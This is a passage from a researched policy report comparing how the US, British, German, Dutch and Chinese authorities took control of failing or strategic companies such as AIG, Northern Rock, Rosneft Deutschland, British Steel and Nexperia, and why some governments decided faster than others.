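The government then took more than five months to obtain the shares. The US Court of Federal Claims found that officials doubted that either the Treasury or the Federal Reserve could lawfully hold voting shares in AIG, though the government disputes that they had such doubts. Officials set up a trust to hold the shares for the Treasury's benefit. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions* gives the trust's purpose as avoiding conflicts of interest and "legal impediments" to direct government control. The three trustees were formally independent, but the New York Fed chose them.

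The New York Fed set up the trust on 16 January 2009, and AIG reported issuing 100,000 preferred shares to it on 4 March. The shares represented about 77.9% of AIG's equity, according to the Federal Reserve Board (2009). The Treasury had separately taken warrants for a further 2% when it put more money into AIG in November 2008.

The shares arrived 173 days after Willumstad's call. The delay made little practical difference, because the government had been running AIG since September. Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress in the month the shares arrived that AIG was "effectively under our control".

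### Northern Rock: five months in search of a buyer

Northern Rock also told the authorities about its troubles before the public knew. On 13 August 2007 it warned its regulator, the Financial Services Authority, that it might not be able to keep funding itself, according to the High Court of Justice's *SRM Global Master Fund LP v The Commissioners of Her Majesty's Treasury* (2009). On 3 September the Treasury, the Bank of England and the regulator agreed in principle to support it. The BBC reported the plan on the evening of 13 September, and the company confirmed it the next morning. Customers withdrew about £4.6 billion over the next few days.

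In August, three banks had shown interest in buying Northern Rock, but by 6 September only Lloyds TSB was left. It wanted the Bank of England to stand ready to lend it £20–30 billion over two years. The authorities refused because such a loan would have been state aid and given Lloyds an unfair advantage over other bidders. Lloyds pulled out on 17 September, the day the Treasury announced that it would guarantee Northern Rock's deposits. The guarantee ended the queues outside branches, but customers withdrew another £4.4 billion by the end of the month.

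In late September the Treasury compared its options. According to the National Audit Office, British law had no special procedure for a failed bank, so if Northern Rock had gone into administration, a form of insolvency, depositors would have waited for months alongside other creditors. Taxpayers might have lost £2–10 billion. An orderly closure would also have been difficult, because Northern Rock closed accounts by hand. It estimated that paying everyone back would take 10 to 12 weeks, with mistakes in up to a quarter of cases.

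The Treasury thought public ownership would best limit the immediate danger to the financial system. But it feared legal action by shareholders and harm to Britain's reputation as a financial centre, and it still hoped for a private buyer. It also had no power to nationalise, so officials first had to draft a law.

The Treasury was partly to blame for this. It had rehearsed the failure of a large bank with the other authorities in 2004. By 2005 they had concluded that the law only allowed them to bail a bank out or let it collapse, and that they would need other options in a crisis. But the Treasury did not treat the problem as a priority while the economy was doing well. When the run began, its financial stability team had 16 officials under one senior civil servant. In the UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), Edward Leigh, who chaired the committee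 that examines public spending, said the Treasury was "caught flat-footed".

Northern Rock ran the next sale process itself, and the Treasury, following legal advice, kept its distance. By 12 October, 14 potential bidders had expressed interest, and ten non-binding proposals arrived on 16 November. Press reports about the bidding then set off another run, in which customers withdrew over £1 billion in a week. To calm them, Northern Rock announced on 26 November that it would move ahead with a group led by Virgin, although the group had made no binding offer. By 6 December, the group's banks could not commit money before mid-January, and another leading bidder, JC Flowers, had dropped out.

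The Treasury now had a draft bill. Ministers had to introduce it by 14 December, day 91, for it to go before Parliament ahead of the Christmas break. They let the date pass and asked Goldman Sachs, the Treasury's financial adviser, to design a new way to finance a private sale. The lack of a law helps explain the first three months of the delay, but the remaining 70 days came mainly from the decision to keep looking for a buyer.

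In January the Treasury's lawyers revised their advice, saying that the Treasury could impose conditions without becoming responsible for running the company because any sale would now depend on public money. On 21 January it offered to guarantee up to £27 billion of bonds to finance a purchase. It also said publicly that it would legislate to take the shares if no acceptable buyer came forward.

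Northern Rock's shareholders could still resist, an opportunity AIG's shareholders never had. At a meeting on 15 January, two hedge funds tried to stop the directors from issuing shares or selling assets without shareholders' consent. They won a majority of the votes but not the three-quarters they needed. Some large shareholders also opposed a sale to Virgin.

European state aid rules set the final deadline, requiring Britain to give the European Commission a plan for Northern Rock by 17 March. Only Virgin and the bank's own managers submitted final bids, and both wanted continuing public support. The Treasury estimated that the bids would cost taxpayers £1.9–2.2 billion, compared with £1.3 billion for three years of public ownership. The estimate for public ownership depended heavily on the price at which the state could later sell the bank.

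The value of the five-month search is disputed. The National Audit Office judged that the analysis behind the final decision was "sufficiently robust". Three years later, the parliamentary committee concluded that the Treasury had taken too long (Johnstone, 2012, *Treasury too slow to buy up Northern Rock, says PAC*). The committee was writing with hindsight, since credit markets had looked more likely to recover in October 2007 than they did a year later. But by mid-December the Treasury knew that private lenders would not provide enough to repay the Bank of England, which made its case for waiting much weaker.

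### Five days in February

The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, announced the nationalisation of Northern Rock on Sunday 17 February 2008 and promised a bill for the next day. The Banking (Special Provisions) Act became law on Thursday the 21st. The Treasury made the order for the bank the same day, and it took effect at the start of Friday the 22nd.

The Act allowed the Treasury to transfer the shares of any authorised British deposit-taker, not only Northern Rock. The Treasury could do this either to counter a serious threat to the financial system or to protect the public interest where it had already given the institution financial help to keep the system stable. HM Treasury's *The Northern Rock plc Transfer Order 2008* (2008) relied on the second purpose.

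Under the order, all the shares passed to the Treasury Solicitor, a government legal officer, as the Treasury's nominee. The transfer was valid even without consents that the law would normally require. From the first moment of the 22nd, the Treasury Solicitor counted as the company's only shareholder, whatever the register showed, and nobody else could use any right attached to the shares. The order also cancelled employees' rights to receive shares in future.

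Parliament did not have to approve the transfer order in advance, although either House could annul it afterwards. The order setting up the compensation scheme needed a vote in both Houses, but the Treasury made that order three weeks later, so the state could take the company before settling the price. Ron Sandler became executive chairman, and by 26 February Northern Rock had a largely new board.

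Parliament could work this fast because officials had been drafting legislation since the autumn and the government had a majority. The Act then saved time in the next case. On Saturday 27 September 2008 the Financial Services Authority decided that Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage lender, could no longer take deposits. By Monday a subsidiary of the Spanish bank Santander had bought its savings accounts and branches, and the rest was passing into public ownership. The National Audit Office calls having suitable powers "crucial" to that speed. Preparation also helped, because the authorities had been watching Bradford & Bingley for some time and had already looked into who might buy it.

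### Consent and compulsion

Washington's method gave officials control faster. US officials were directing AIG five days after learning how much cash it needed. British ministers left Northern Rock's directors in charge until February 2008, even though far more public money was at risk in the bank by October 2007 than in August.

The two governments were much closer in how long they took to gain ownership. London held Northern Rock's shares 161 days after the public announcement of emergency support, and the American trust held AIG's after 169 days. The order reverses if the count starts from each company's private warning to the authorities, with 193 days for Northern Rock and 173 for AIG.

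The American approach also left more legal questions unresolved. Washington had to improvise a trust and rely on a lending power that made no provision for shares, and a shareholder was still challenging the deal in court more than eight years later. Northern Rock was nationalised under an Act of Parliament, and its former owners went to court only over their compensation.

A statute also lets a government take over a company without its consent. Northern Rock's directors could not have blocked the takeover in February 2008, while the AIG rescue would have failed if six more directors had voted against it. London had to obtain this power before it could take over Northern Rock, but once it had the power, it took control of Bradford & Bingley in two days.

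### The powers each country kept

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which banned loans like the one to AIG and created a takeover power instead. Under the amended section 13(3), the Federal Reserve may make emergency loans only with the Treasury secretary's approval and through a programme open to a broad group of borrowers. It may not lend to insolvent firms or set up a programme to save a single company from bankruptcy. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit noted that the Federal Reserve must also report what it receives in return for its help, including any "items of value".

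The new power, called "orderly liquidation authority", is in Title II of the Act. For most companies, the process begins with a recommendation from two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors and two-thirds of the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that closes failed banks. For a group like AIG, whose largest business is insurance, the head of the Federal Insurance Office takes the FDIC's place. The Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, must then find that the company is failing or close to it, and that an ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm the financial system.

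If the company's directors agree, the FDIC takes charge. If they object, the Treasury secretary secretly asks a federal court in Washington for an order putting the FDIC in charge. The judge can refuse only if the secretary was arbitrary in concluding that the company is a financial company and is failing. If the judge doesn't rule within 24 hours, the request is granted automatically.

Once appointed, the FDIC has the powers of the company's directors, managers and shareholders, much like a Chinese takeover team. But a Chinese takeover can end with the company back in business, while Title II requires the FDIC to liquidate the company and forbids it to become a shareholder. The US government would have to use another law to keep a firm running under state ownership, as it did with AIG.

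Britain made its emergency powers permanent with the Banking Act 2009, which received royal assent just before the one-year power to make transfer orders under the 2008 Act ran out. Under it, the authorities can sell a failing bank to a private buyer, move its business to a temporary "bridge bank" controlled by the Bank of England, or nationalise it. The regulator must first conclude that the bank is failing or likely to fail and that nothing else is likely to save it. To nationalise the bank, the Treasury must also meet a test close to the one in the 2008 Act. It can then take the shares by order, without a new law or the owners' consent.

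Both laws apply mainly to financial companies, so neither would cover a manufacturer or a software company, however dangerous its collapse might be. Title II covers bank holding companies, certain firms supervised by the Federal Reserve, and other companies that earn at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities. The British Act first covered banks and building societies. Parliament later extended it to investment firms, clearing houses (which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets) and other companies in banking groups.

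The American government has less room to act with such companies than it had in 2008. The old section 13(3) applied to any corporation that couldn't borrow elsewhere, so the Federal Reserve could in principle have offered AIG's terms to a carmaker. The Federal Reserve can still lend to industrial companies through a broad programme, but it can't design a rescue around one of them and ask for control in return. British ministers would need a new Act of Parliament, as they did in September 2007, although they now have a recent model to copy.

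## How have European governments taken control of foreign-owned industrial companies since 2022?

British ministers needed a new Act when the next crisis came outside finance. In April 2025 Parliament interrupted its Easter break and passed one on a single Saturday to stop British Steel's Chinese owner from letting the blast furnaces go cold. Germany had given itself a standing power over energy companies in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Dutch government used a 1952 law to get a say over the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia. All three governments cared more about keeping production going than about ownership, though Britain and Germany have each ended up owning a company they first meant only to run.

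### The German order, step by step

Section 17 of Germany's Energy Security Act covers companies that operate critical energy infrastructure, such as refineries and gas stores, either themselves or through an affiliate. Before intervening, the economy ministry must find a concrete danger that the company will otherwise stop performing its public function, and that this would threaten energy supplies. The text, in TH Wildau's *Gesetz zur Sicherung der Energieversorgung*, requires neither foreign ownership nor wrongdoing, so the ministry does not have to prove anything about the owner's intentions.

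The ministry then issues the order without approval from a judge or parliament, and the order takes effect on publication. Rosneft later complained that it had been given little or no chance to respond beforehand, but the Federal Administrative Court excused the ministry because the danger was imminent, according to Reed Smith.

From then on the Bundesnetzagentur holds the votes and can hire and dismiss managers. At Rosneft Deutschland it appointed another chief executive on 21 September 2022, five days after the order. It added a second in August 2023 and was still filling top posts in January 2026, according to its list of announcements. Under Section 5 of the Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz edition), objections and court challenges don't suspend the order, and the agency ran Rosneft Deutschland throughout the five months that Rosneft's first case took.

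A German trusteeship order can last up to six months. The ministry can renew it for up to six months at a time if the original conditions still hold. Section 17 sets no limit on the number of renewals, so there is no fixed date by which the state has to leave. A Chinese takeover can start with a longer term, but the law caps it at two years.

Section 18 of the Act also allows a stronger measure, expropriation. A later bill in the Bundestag proposed adding a section 17b for cases in which trusteeship isn't enough. The new section would let the trustee order wider transfers of the company's assets where energy supplies depend on them.

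### Gazprom Germania: the order came before the law

The ministry took charge of Gazprom Germania on 4 April 2022, 39 days after Russia invaded Ukraine. At that time, Germany's Energy Security Act had no section 17. The act dated from the oil crisis of the 1970s and let the government ration energy and cap its price. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it gave the government no express power to act against a particular company.

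The ministry couldn't wait for a better law because Gazprom had announced a few days earlier that it was giving up the company, and an obscure new owner had ordered the company's liquidation. The ministry therefore used the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which deals with foreign acquisitions and cross-border trade. Legal critics found the decision politically understandable but doubted that foreign trade law allowed a trusteeship at all.

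The German parliament amended the Energy Security Act that spring to add the trusteeship power, after the government had already taken control of Gazprom Germania. Britain had passed its legislation before taking over Northern Rock. Berlin accepted a weaker legal footing so that it could act within days of Gazprom's announcement. It nationalised Gazprom Germania that November, and the business now trades as SEFE (Securing Energy for Europe).

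### Rosneft Deutschland: six renewals and then no end date

The Rosneft Deutschland order came on 16 September 2022, 204 days after the invasion. The government could have used Section 17 for roughly the last four months of that time, so the lack of a legal power explains only part of the wait.

The ministry first tried a milder measure, answering the company's call for help in March with a letter of comfort stating that EU sanctions did not apply to Rosneft's German subsidiaries. The company later asked for another letter, but according to Reed Smith the ministry didn't reply and began to consider a trusteeship instead.

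The later signs that capital was leaving raised fears of an insolvency that could have spread well beyond Rosneft. Rosneft holds stakes in three refineries through the two companies under trusteeship, Rosneft Deutschland and RN Refining & Marketing. Its largest stake is 54.17% of the PCK refinery in Schwedt, near the Polish border. PCK supplies north-eastern Germany, including Berlin's airport, and had depended heavily on Russian crude from the Druzhba pipeline.

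The ministry renewed the order six times, as a list kept by Rosneft Deutschland (2022) records:

| Order or renewal | Runs until |
|---|---|
| 16 September 2022 | March 2023 |
| March 2023 | September 2023 |
| 8 September 2023 | 10 March 2024 |
| 7 March 2024 | 10 September 2024 |
| September 2024 | March 2025 |
| 10 March 2025 | 10 September 2025 |
| 8 September 2025 | 10 March 2026 |
| 27 February 2026 (new legal basis) | No end date |

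By the sixth renewal, part of the case for keeping the trusteeship was the disruption that ending it would cause. OSW's *Germany*, an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, reports the ministry's argument that oil suppliers, banks and insurers would not work with refineries under Russian management, and that many contracts let them withdraw if Rosneft regained control. Handing the companies back could therefore have stopped the refineries. That is probably true, but it is hard to see what Rosneft could have done to change this, short of selling.

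Rosneft promised to sell in four successive agreements with the German government, the last of which set a deadline of 28 February 2026. In 2024 the press reported talks with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and Kazakhstan's state oil company, but OSW saw no progress in 2025 and concluded that Rosneft was stalling.

The German government could have expropriated Rosneft's shares, but OSW lists several reasons why it held back. Russia might have retaliated against German companies still operating there, or found a pretext to cut off the Kazakh oil that reaches Schwedt by pipeline. A compensation claim could also have run to billions of euros. The Greens and the Left wanted expropriation anyway. Michael Kellner, a Green member of parliament from Brandenburg, told the regional newspaper MOZ that with hindsight the state should have expropriated Rosneft straight away (*PCK Erdölraffinerie Schwedt*).

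American sanctions ended the cycle of renewals. In October 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Russian oil companies and exempted the German subsidiaries only until 29 April 2026. Some contractors refused to sign anything that ran beyond April. Since refineries order crude weeks ahead, PCK reportedly faced a risk of insolvency well before the exemption ran out. According to OSW's *The indefinite derogation of Rosneft's German assets from US sanctions*, the press reported that Washington had promised a permanent exemption if Germany replaced its six-month orders with an open-ended form of control.

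Parliament passed the necessary change in about a month. On 27 February 2026 the ministry replaced the old order with an indefinite one under section 6a of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act. A week earlier the European Commission had approved the ministry taking sole control of the two companies, according to Interfax's *OFAC issues open-ended license for transactions with Rosneft's German subsidiaries* (2026). The United States issued its open-ended licence on 5 March.

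The new order still requires that EU sanctions bar the company from doing business and that this creates a risk, such as a failure to meet essential demand in at least part of Germany. If the EU lifted those sanctions, the ministry would lose its legal basis, even if it still thought Rosneft an unsafe owner. Under section 17, the ministry did not need sanctions to be in place, but it had to justify its control every six months.

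More than four years after the first order, Rosneft still owns the shares, so it has not been paid for them. It sued over the open-ended order, but the case is on hold, according to a government answer reported in *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026). MOZ's *PCK in Schwedt* describes how the unsettled ownership has held back investment in Schwedt. Both a sale and nationalisation were still under discussion when the ministry made the new order.

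### British Steel: an Act in one day

Jingye Group, a Chinese steelmaker, bought British Steel out of insolvency in March 2020. British Steel's works at Scunthorpe, in eastern England, have the last two working blast furnaces in Britain. A blast furnace has to stay hot, and restarting one that has cooled is costly and complicated, so an owner can close the plant by not buying ore.

Jingye and the government had been negotiating since January 2023 over the cost of converting the works to electric furnaces. At one point Jingye asked for £744 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026). On 24 March 2025 the Department for Business and Trade offered £500 million. Jingye refused the next day because it found the sum too low and the conditions onerous. On 27 March British Steel announced that it was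 consulting its staff on closing the furnaces, citing losses of £700,000 a day.

At first, officials advised ministers not to prevent the closure, writing on 28 March that there was "no affordable solution" for steelmaking at Scunthorpe. The department also had no budget or legal power to intervene. Three days later, it learned of cancelled orders and diverted cargoes, which left only a few days before raw materials fell to the minimum the furnaces needed. The government offered to buy the materials but failed to reach an agreement with Jingye in meetings on 9 and 10 April.

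Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act on Saturday 12 April, in six hours according to a Jingye statement carried by AAP. Officials and their advisers from Ernst & Young were in Scunthorpe that evening, 16 days after the public announcement and 12 days after the news about the raw materials. The government had already considered emergency legislation in an assessment of its options in October 2024, while it was still negotiating.

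The official notes to the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025) describe two ways that the business secretary can run a steelworks without buying it. If a plant is at risk of falling idle, the secretary can send the company written directions, for example to sign contracts, make payments or stay out of insolvency proceedings. Anyone who disobeys without a reasonable excuse faces up to two years in prison. If the company fails to comply, or the secretary thinks that it might, the secretary can take control of the plant without court approval and do anything with it that the company could. The notes mention the High Court only in connection with injunctions that the government can seek against the company or its owners.

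On the first day, ministers ordered British Steel to keep the furnaces going, report daily and let officials in. Jingye's representatives lost access to the site and to the company's accounts. British Steel announced an interim chief executive on 14 April, and a shipment of raw materials reached the nearby port on 15 April. Supplies were still tight, and on 25 April the works was one day away from its minimum stock of iron ore pellets.

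The 2025 Act left Jingye owning its shares, much as a German trusteeship would, but without a six-month limit. The government also had to pay the bills, and by the end of January 2026 the department had spent £377 million, including £15 million on advisers. Production had missed its target in almost every week. The government's spending counts as a loan, but the National Audit Office saw no sign that British Steel could repay it, and criticised ministers for intervening without a clear exit strategy. By May, spending on working capital alone had reached about £484 million, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2026).

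The same statement announced a bill to let the government nationalise steel companies. Ministers had sought a commercial deal with Jingye but concluded it would be poor value for taxpayers. The bill received royal assent on 15 July, according to UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 Work packageable things* (2026), and by 16 July British Steel belonged to the state. The government had timed the transfer for outside working hours, so the regulations for it took effect before Parliament had seen them. A minister, Blair McDougall, apologised to the Commons for this, citing the "commercial and diplomatic sensitivities" of the transfer, in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026).

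The government took control of the steelworks through an Act passed in one day. Ownership required a second Act and came 460 days after control, or 476 days after the closure announcement.

The price is still in dispute. Jingye paid about £53 million for the company in 2020, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026), while the accounts of Jingye's British holding company record £30 million in cash. Jingye also pledged to invest £1.2 billion. McDougall told the Commons that the government would appoint an independent valuer in the autumn and that the valuer might set compensation at nil. During the bill's passage, the government accepted amendments requiring the valuer to take account of environmental and safety liabilities, according to Westminster Brief. These liabilities could be very large at an old steelworks and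 would reduce any compensation Jingye receives.

Jingye argues that it lost its company in April 2025 because it no longer had control or any economic benefit from its shares. Under the first Act, compensation had to wait until the intervention ended, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Jingye Group* (2026). Jingye therefore went 15 months without the steelworks or a process for pricing it. By June 2026, a few weeks before nationalisation, it had opened consultations under the investment treaty between Britain and China. After nationalisation, it called the takeover an "unlawful expropriation" and threatened international arbitration, according to Eurometal's *Jingye vows legal action, seeks “full recovery” after UK nationalizes British Steel*. China's commerce ministry also protested. If Jingye carries out the threat, arbitrators will decide whether Britain owes it anything,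 which could take years.

### Nexperia: a head office without its factory

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, and carmakers use hundreds of them in every vehicle. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. No minister had used the law this way before. The government said that serious failings in Nexperia's management created a risk that know-how and production capacity would leave Europe.

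The order let the minister block or reverse the company's decisions for a year. It didn't transfer any shares or votes or appoint a manager, so it was weaker than a German trusteeship. The public learned of it only on 12 October.

On 1 October, at the request of other Nexperia executives, the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court that hears disputes about how companies are run, suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng. Within a week it had also put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator and appointed a director with a deciding vote. Combined with the government's action, these measures had much the same effect as the German order, but judges imposed the heavier part and could hear Wingtech's objections during the proceedings. In February 2026 the chamber ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and kept its measures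 in force.

Wingtech had lost formal control of Nexperia in about a week. But Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe and sent them to China, where workers cut them up and packaged and tested the chips. Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, in southern China, handled about 70% of its shipments before the dispute, according to the head of its Chinese business, quoted in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

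On 4 October the Chinese government banned exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. Carmakers in Europe and elsewhere soon warned that they would have to stop production. The Chinese subsidiary told its staff to take instructions from local managers. Head office could do little about it, because the lawful directors in Nijmegen could not enter the building and the officials who could sided with the subsidiary. In late October head office stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the plant had not paid for them. This gave head office some leverage, because the plant needed wafers to operate, but it also deprived Nexperia's own customers of chips.

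The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, after 50 days, as Beijing began to allow exports again. The court's measures stayed in place, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia. The company's two halves also remained split.

Nexperia's Chinese business found other wafers. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the state-run China Daily, says the business's top executive claimed in August 2026 that it had gone from the cutoff to mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers in under 11 months. The executive was speaking at a product launch and had good reason to make the recovery sound complete. In the trade press, Li (2026) wrote in *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* that the Chinese business was speeding up its separation from the European factories and that Nexperia could end up with two separate supply chains.

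The Dutch state never took Nexperia's shares, so there was no purchase price to dispute. Instead, Nexperia and its owner, Wingtech, are suing each other. In September, China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reported that Wingtech was seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.12 billion) from Nexperia and other defendants for carrying out what it calls discriminatory Dutch measures. In November, Nexperia was seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of building a rival supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

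## Measured the same way, which governments were faster, and why?

The US government was the fastest of these governments when it took control of AIG. Britain and Germany were each quick once and slow once, and China was the slowest. This order depends on start dates that are open to dispute, so the table gives a second start date for each company.

| Company | Instrument | Start date | Officials in control | State holds the shares | Second start date (time from then to control) |
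|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Emergency loan with conditions | 12 September 2008: shares end a week in which they almost halved | 17 September 2008 (5 days) | 4 March 2009 (173 days) | 29 July 2008: chief executive asks about borrowing (50 days) |
| British Steel | Act of Parliament, then a second Act | 27 March 2025: company announces plan to close furnaces | 12 April 2025 (16 days) | 16 July 2026 (476 days) | October 2024: officials consider emergency law (about 6 months) |
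| Gazprom Germania | Trusteeship, then nationalisation | 24 February 2022: Russia invades Ukraine | 4 April 2022 (39 days) | 11 November 2022 (260 days) | Week before the order: Gazprom gives up the company (7 days or fewer) |
| Northern Rock | Act of Parliament | 14 September 2007: company announces emergency support | 22 February 2008 (161 days) | 22 February 2008 (161 days) | 13 August 2007: company warns its regulator (193 days) |
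| Rosneft Deutschland | Trusteeship | 24 February 2022: Russia invades Ukraine | 16 September 2022 (204 days) | Never | March 2022: company asks ministry for help (about 6 months) |
| Anbang | Takeover order | 9 June 2017: police detain chairman | 23 February 2018 (259 days) | 22 June 2018 (378 days) | 12 February 2018: regulator writes to managers (11 days) |
| Baoshang Bank | Takeover order | 27 January 2017: authorities take controller from Hong Kong | 24 May 2019 (847 days) | Never | May 2017: task force starts work (about 24 months) |

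Two of the Chinese dates come from press reports. Cole (2017) wrote *Anbang Insurance Chief Wu Xiaohui Said Detained Since Friday* on 13 June, which puts the detention on 9 June. The South China Morning Post's *Financier Xiao Jianhua has shed his stakes* reports that Xiao left Hong Kong on the eve of the Lunar New Year. Anbang's ownership date is the day the regulator announced its approval of the transfer, but Caixin's *How China's Regulators Dismantled a Financial Empire* (2020) reports that the state fund already held about 98% in May 2018, some weeks earlier.

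Measured from the second start dates, Gazprom Germania ranks first and AIG drops to third. British Steel, Rosneft Deutschland and Northern Rock each took roughly six months. Anbang rises from sixth to second, but only because its count now starts at the regulator's own decision. Northern Rock would take five days if counted the same way, from the announcement of its nationalisation.

Baoshang was the slowest by any measure. Even from the starting point most favorable to the government, the bank's failure to publish its 2017 annual report, the takeover took up to 17 months, since the report can't have been overdue before 2018. AIG's time is also longer if the count starts earlier. The company had been short of cash since 2007, and in May 2008 it raised $20 billion from investors, which the US Court of Federal Claims noted was the largest private capital raising in history at the time. Counting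 from May 2008 gives about four months.

The order changes again for ownership. Northern Rock is first, AIG is second, and British Steel drops to last among the five companies whose shares the state acquired.

The two Chinese takeovers were the slowest to reach control, but there are also large differences within countries, which a country's political system can't explain. Britain took ten times as long to gain control of Northern Rock as of British Steel, and Germany took five times as long with Rosneft Deutschland as with Gazprom Germania.

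### Deciding took longer than acting

Every government in the table moved quickly once it had decided to act. AIG's new chief executive was giving instructions the morning after the Federal Reserve Board approved the loan. British officials were in Scunthorpe two days after the last talks with Jingye failed. The German and Chinese orders took effect the day they were published. The last step took at most 11 days, in the case of Anbang, counting from the regulator's letter.

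These figures make Germany and China look slightly faster than they were, because outsiders don't know which day their officials privately decided to act. Still, the last step took between zero and 11 days, while the whole process took between 5 and 847, so nearly all of the difference between governments came from how long they took to decide.

### Why some governments decided faster

Governments that already had a legal power to take over a company were not consistently faster than those that first had to pass a law. Chinese regulators had such a power throughout, yet the two slowest cases are theirs. The German ministry had a suitable power for about four months before using it on Rosneft Deutschland. British ministers had no such power over a steelworks and still took control in 16 days.

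The law matters more within one country. Britain took 161 days to take over Northern Rock, but only two to take over Bradford & Bingley once the emergency Act was in place. But Britain had lacked such a law partly because it had not been a priority. According to the National Audit Office, the authorities decided in December 2006 and March 2007 to develop a special insolvency procedure for banks. They published a first discussion paper in October 2007, a month after the run on Northern Rock. A few months later, Parliament passed the emergency Act in four days.

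Company consent doesn't explain much of the difference in speed either. AIG's directors agreed to the government's terms and officials had control within a day. HNA also invited the Hainan government in, but that took about 26 months from its first cash shortage. Rosneft Deutschland's managers asked the German government for help six months before the trusteeship. Jingye refused Britain's offer, yet it lost control of British Steel faster than any of the others except AIG. Consent made the AIG rescue possible by making up for a legal power the government lacked, but the deadline depended on when the company would run out of cash.

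A visible crisis puts pressure on ministers, and Baoshang, whose losses were hidden, was the slowest case. Anbang and Northern Rock are the exceptions. Reports such as Reuters' *Anbang Insurance Says Its Chairman Is Stepping Aside* (2017) made the news from Anbang public within days, but the takeover came eight months later. At Northern Rock, the Treasury's guarantee ended the queues outside branches, which removed most of the pressure to find a permanent solution.

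In both this case and AIG's, the government used public money to stop a run. Much of the gap between 5 days for AIG and 161 here comes from what each government asked for when it first put money in. Washington demanded control in return for its first loan. London gave its guarantee first, then spent five months looking for someone else to take the company on, partly because its lawyers had warned it against acting like a director.

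Political will is the hardest explanation to test, because people usually infer it from the speed it is meant to explain. Anbang is one case where there is other evidence of it. In December 2017 the Chinese leadership began a campaign against financial risk, one of Xi Jinping's three "critical battles", as Caixin reports. The authorities took over Anbang about two months later. But Baoshang was a target of the same campaign, under the same leaders, and the authorities did not take it over until 15 months after Anbang.

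Coordination among agencies is also an incomplete explanation. The Federal Reserve and the US Treasury worked closely together at AIG and acted fast. The UK Treasury had about 24 officials on its core Northern Rock team by mid-October 2007, but the people the National Audit Office interviewed complained about rapid turnover among them. The turnover probably caused some delay, but it can't explain the ten weeks after mid-December, when the Treasury had a draft bill and chose not to introduce it.

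Deadlines fit the table better than any of these explanations. The three fastest governments all faced a deadline they could not put off without taking control or paying a great deal. AIG was going to run out of cash the next day, the blast furnaces would have gone cold, and Gazprom Germania's new owner had ordered its liquidation. Northern Rock, Anbang and Baoshang could all keep going for months on guarantees, asset sales or new borrowing. But this pattern was found after the fact in seven cases, and it is easy to explain away any slow case by saying its deadline wasn't real.

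### Why Chinese authorities wait

Fear of contagion is the best-documented reason. According to Caixin's *With Bank Lifelines, Regulators Weigh Stability Against Accountability* (2019), a source close to the central bank's financial stability bureau said that it would "first consider tackling systemic risks" and worry later about moral hazard, the tendency of people to take bigger risks when they expect a rescue.

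The International Monetary Fund's *Financial System Stability Assessment* (2025) for China modelled how one institution's failure would spread to others and found that even some smaller city banks could cause serious losses elsewhere, probably because they trade with so many partners. Baoshang, with its 700 interbank partners, fits that description. In a separate exercise on direct lending between banks, the IMF had data on less than a tenth of the exposures, so it treats that estimate of contagion as a minimum.

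American officials were just as afraid of contagion in September 2008, and that fear made them hurry, because AIG was about to fail without intervention and waiting would have led to contagion. Baoshang's lenders, however, were calm because they assumed that the state stood behind every bank. Chinese officials risked starting a panic if they acted, since a takeover that imposed losses on those lenders would end that assumption.

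The fear was justified. Liu (2020), in *Chinese banking failure*, found that after the takeover, changes in one interest rate stopped feeding through to others in the normal way. Liu still considers the failure, and the state's gradual withdrawal of its implicit guarantee, good for Chinese banking. If so, the authorities were right about the short-term harm but may have given it too much weight.

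Local interests also cause delay. The Communist Party's anti-corruption body described regulators and the institutions they supervised as a family of "cats and mice", with regulators serving as foot soldiers for illegal conglomerates, according to Caixin's *China's Graft Busters Reveal Shocking Corruption Among Local Regulators* (2021). But the Party has an interest in blaming corrupt individuals for a failure of the whole system, and local corruption explains little of the delay at Baoshang after May 2017.

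Another cause is divided responsibility. The IMF calls China's crisis management "mired in unpredictable and inefficient decision-making". Central and local authorities each hold some of the powers, no single agency leads, and political bodies make the decisions. Officials often step in early, before anyone has formally declared a bank unviable, and try to broker a deal that spreads the losses among state-owned institutions, while the formal takeover comes late.

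The IMF studied the system as it stood in 2023 and 2024, but its description fits earlier cases well. Shandong province sent a team to manage Hengfeng Bank in 2017, after investigators began looking into its chairman. Two years later the bank had still not published accounts for 2017 or 2018, and officials approved its restructuring plan only in August 2019, Caixin reports. In 2018 officials also arranged for a state-owned investment company from Shenzhen to buy a large stake in Baoshang, then discovered that the bank was in worse shape than they had thought, two people familiar with the matter told the Macau Daily Times. The sale collapsed and the takeover followed. This is the most direct evidence that the authorities spent part of those 28 months looking for a buyer, much as the British Treasury did.

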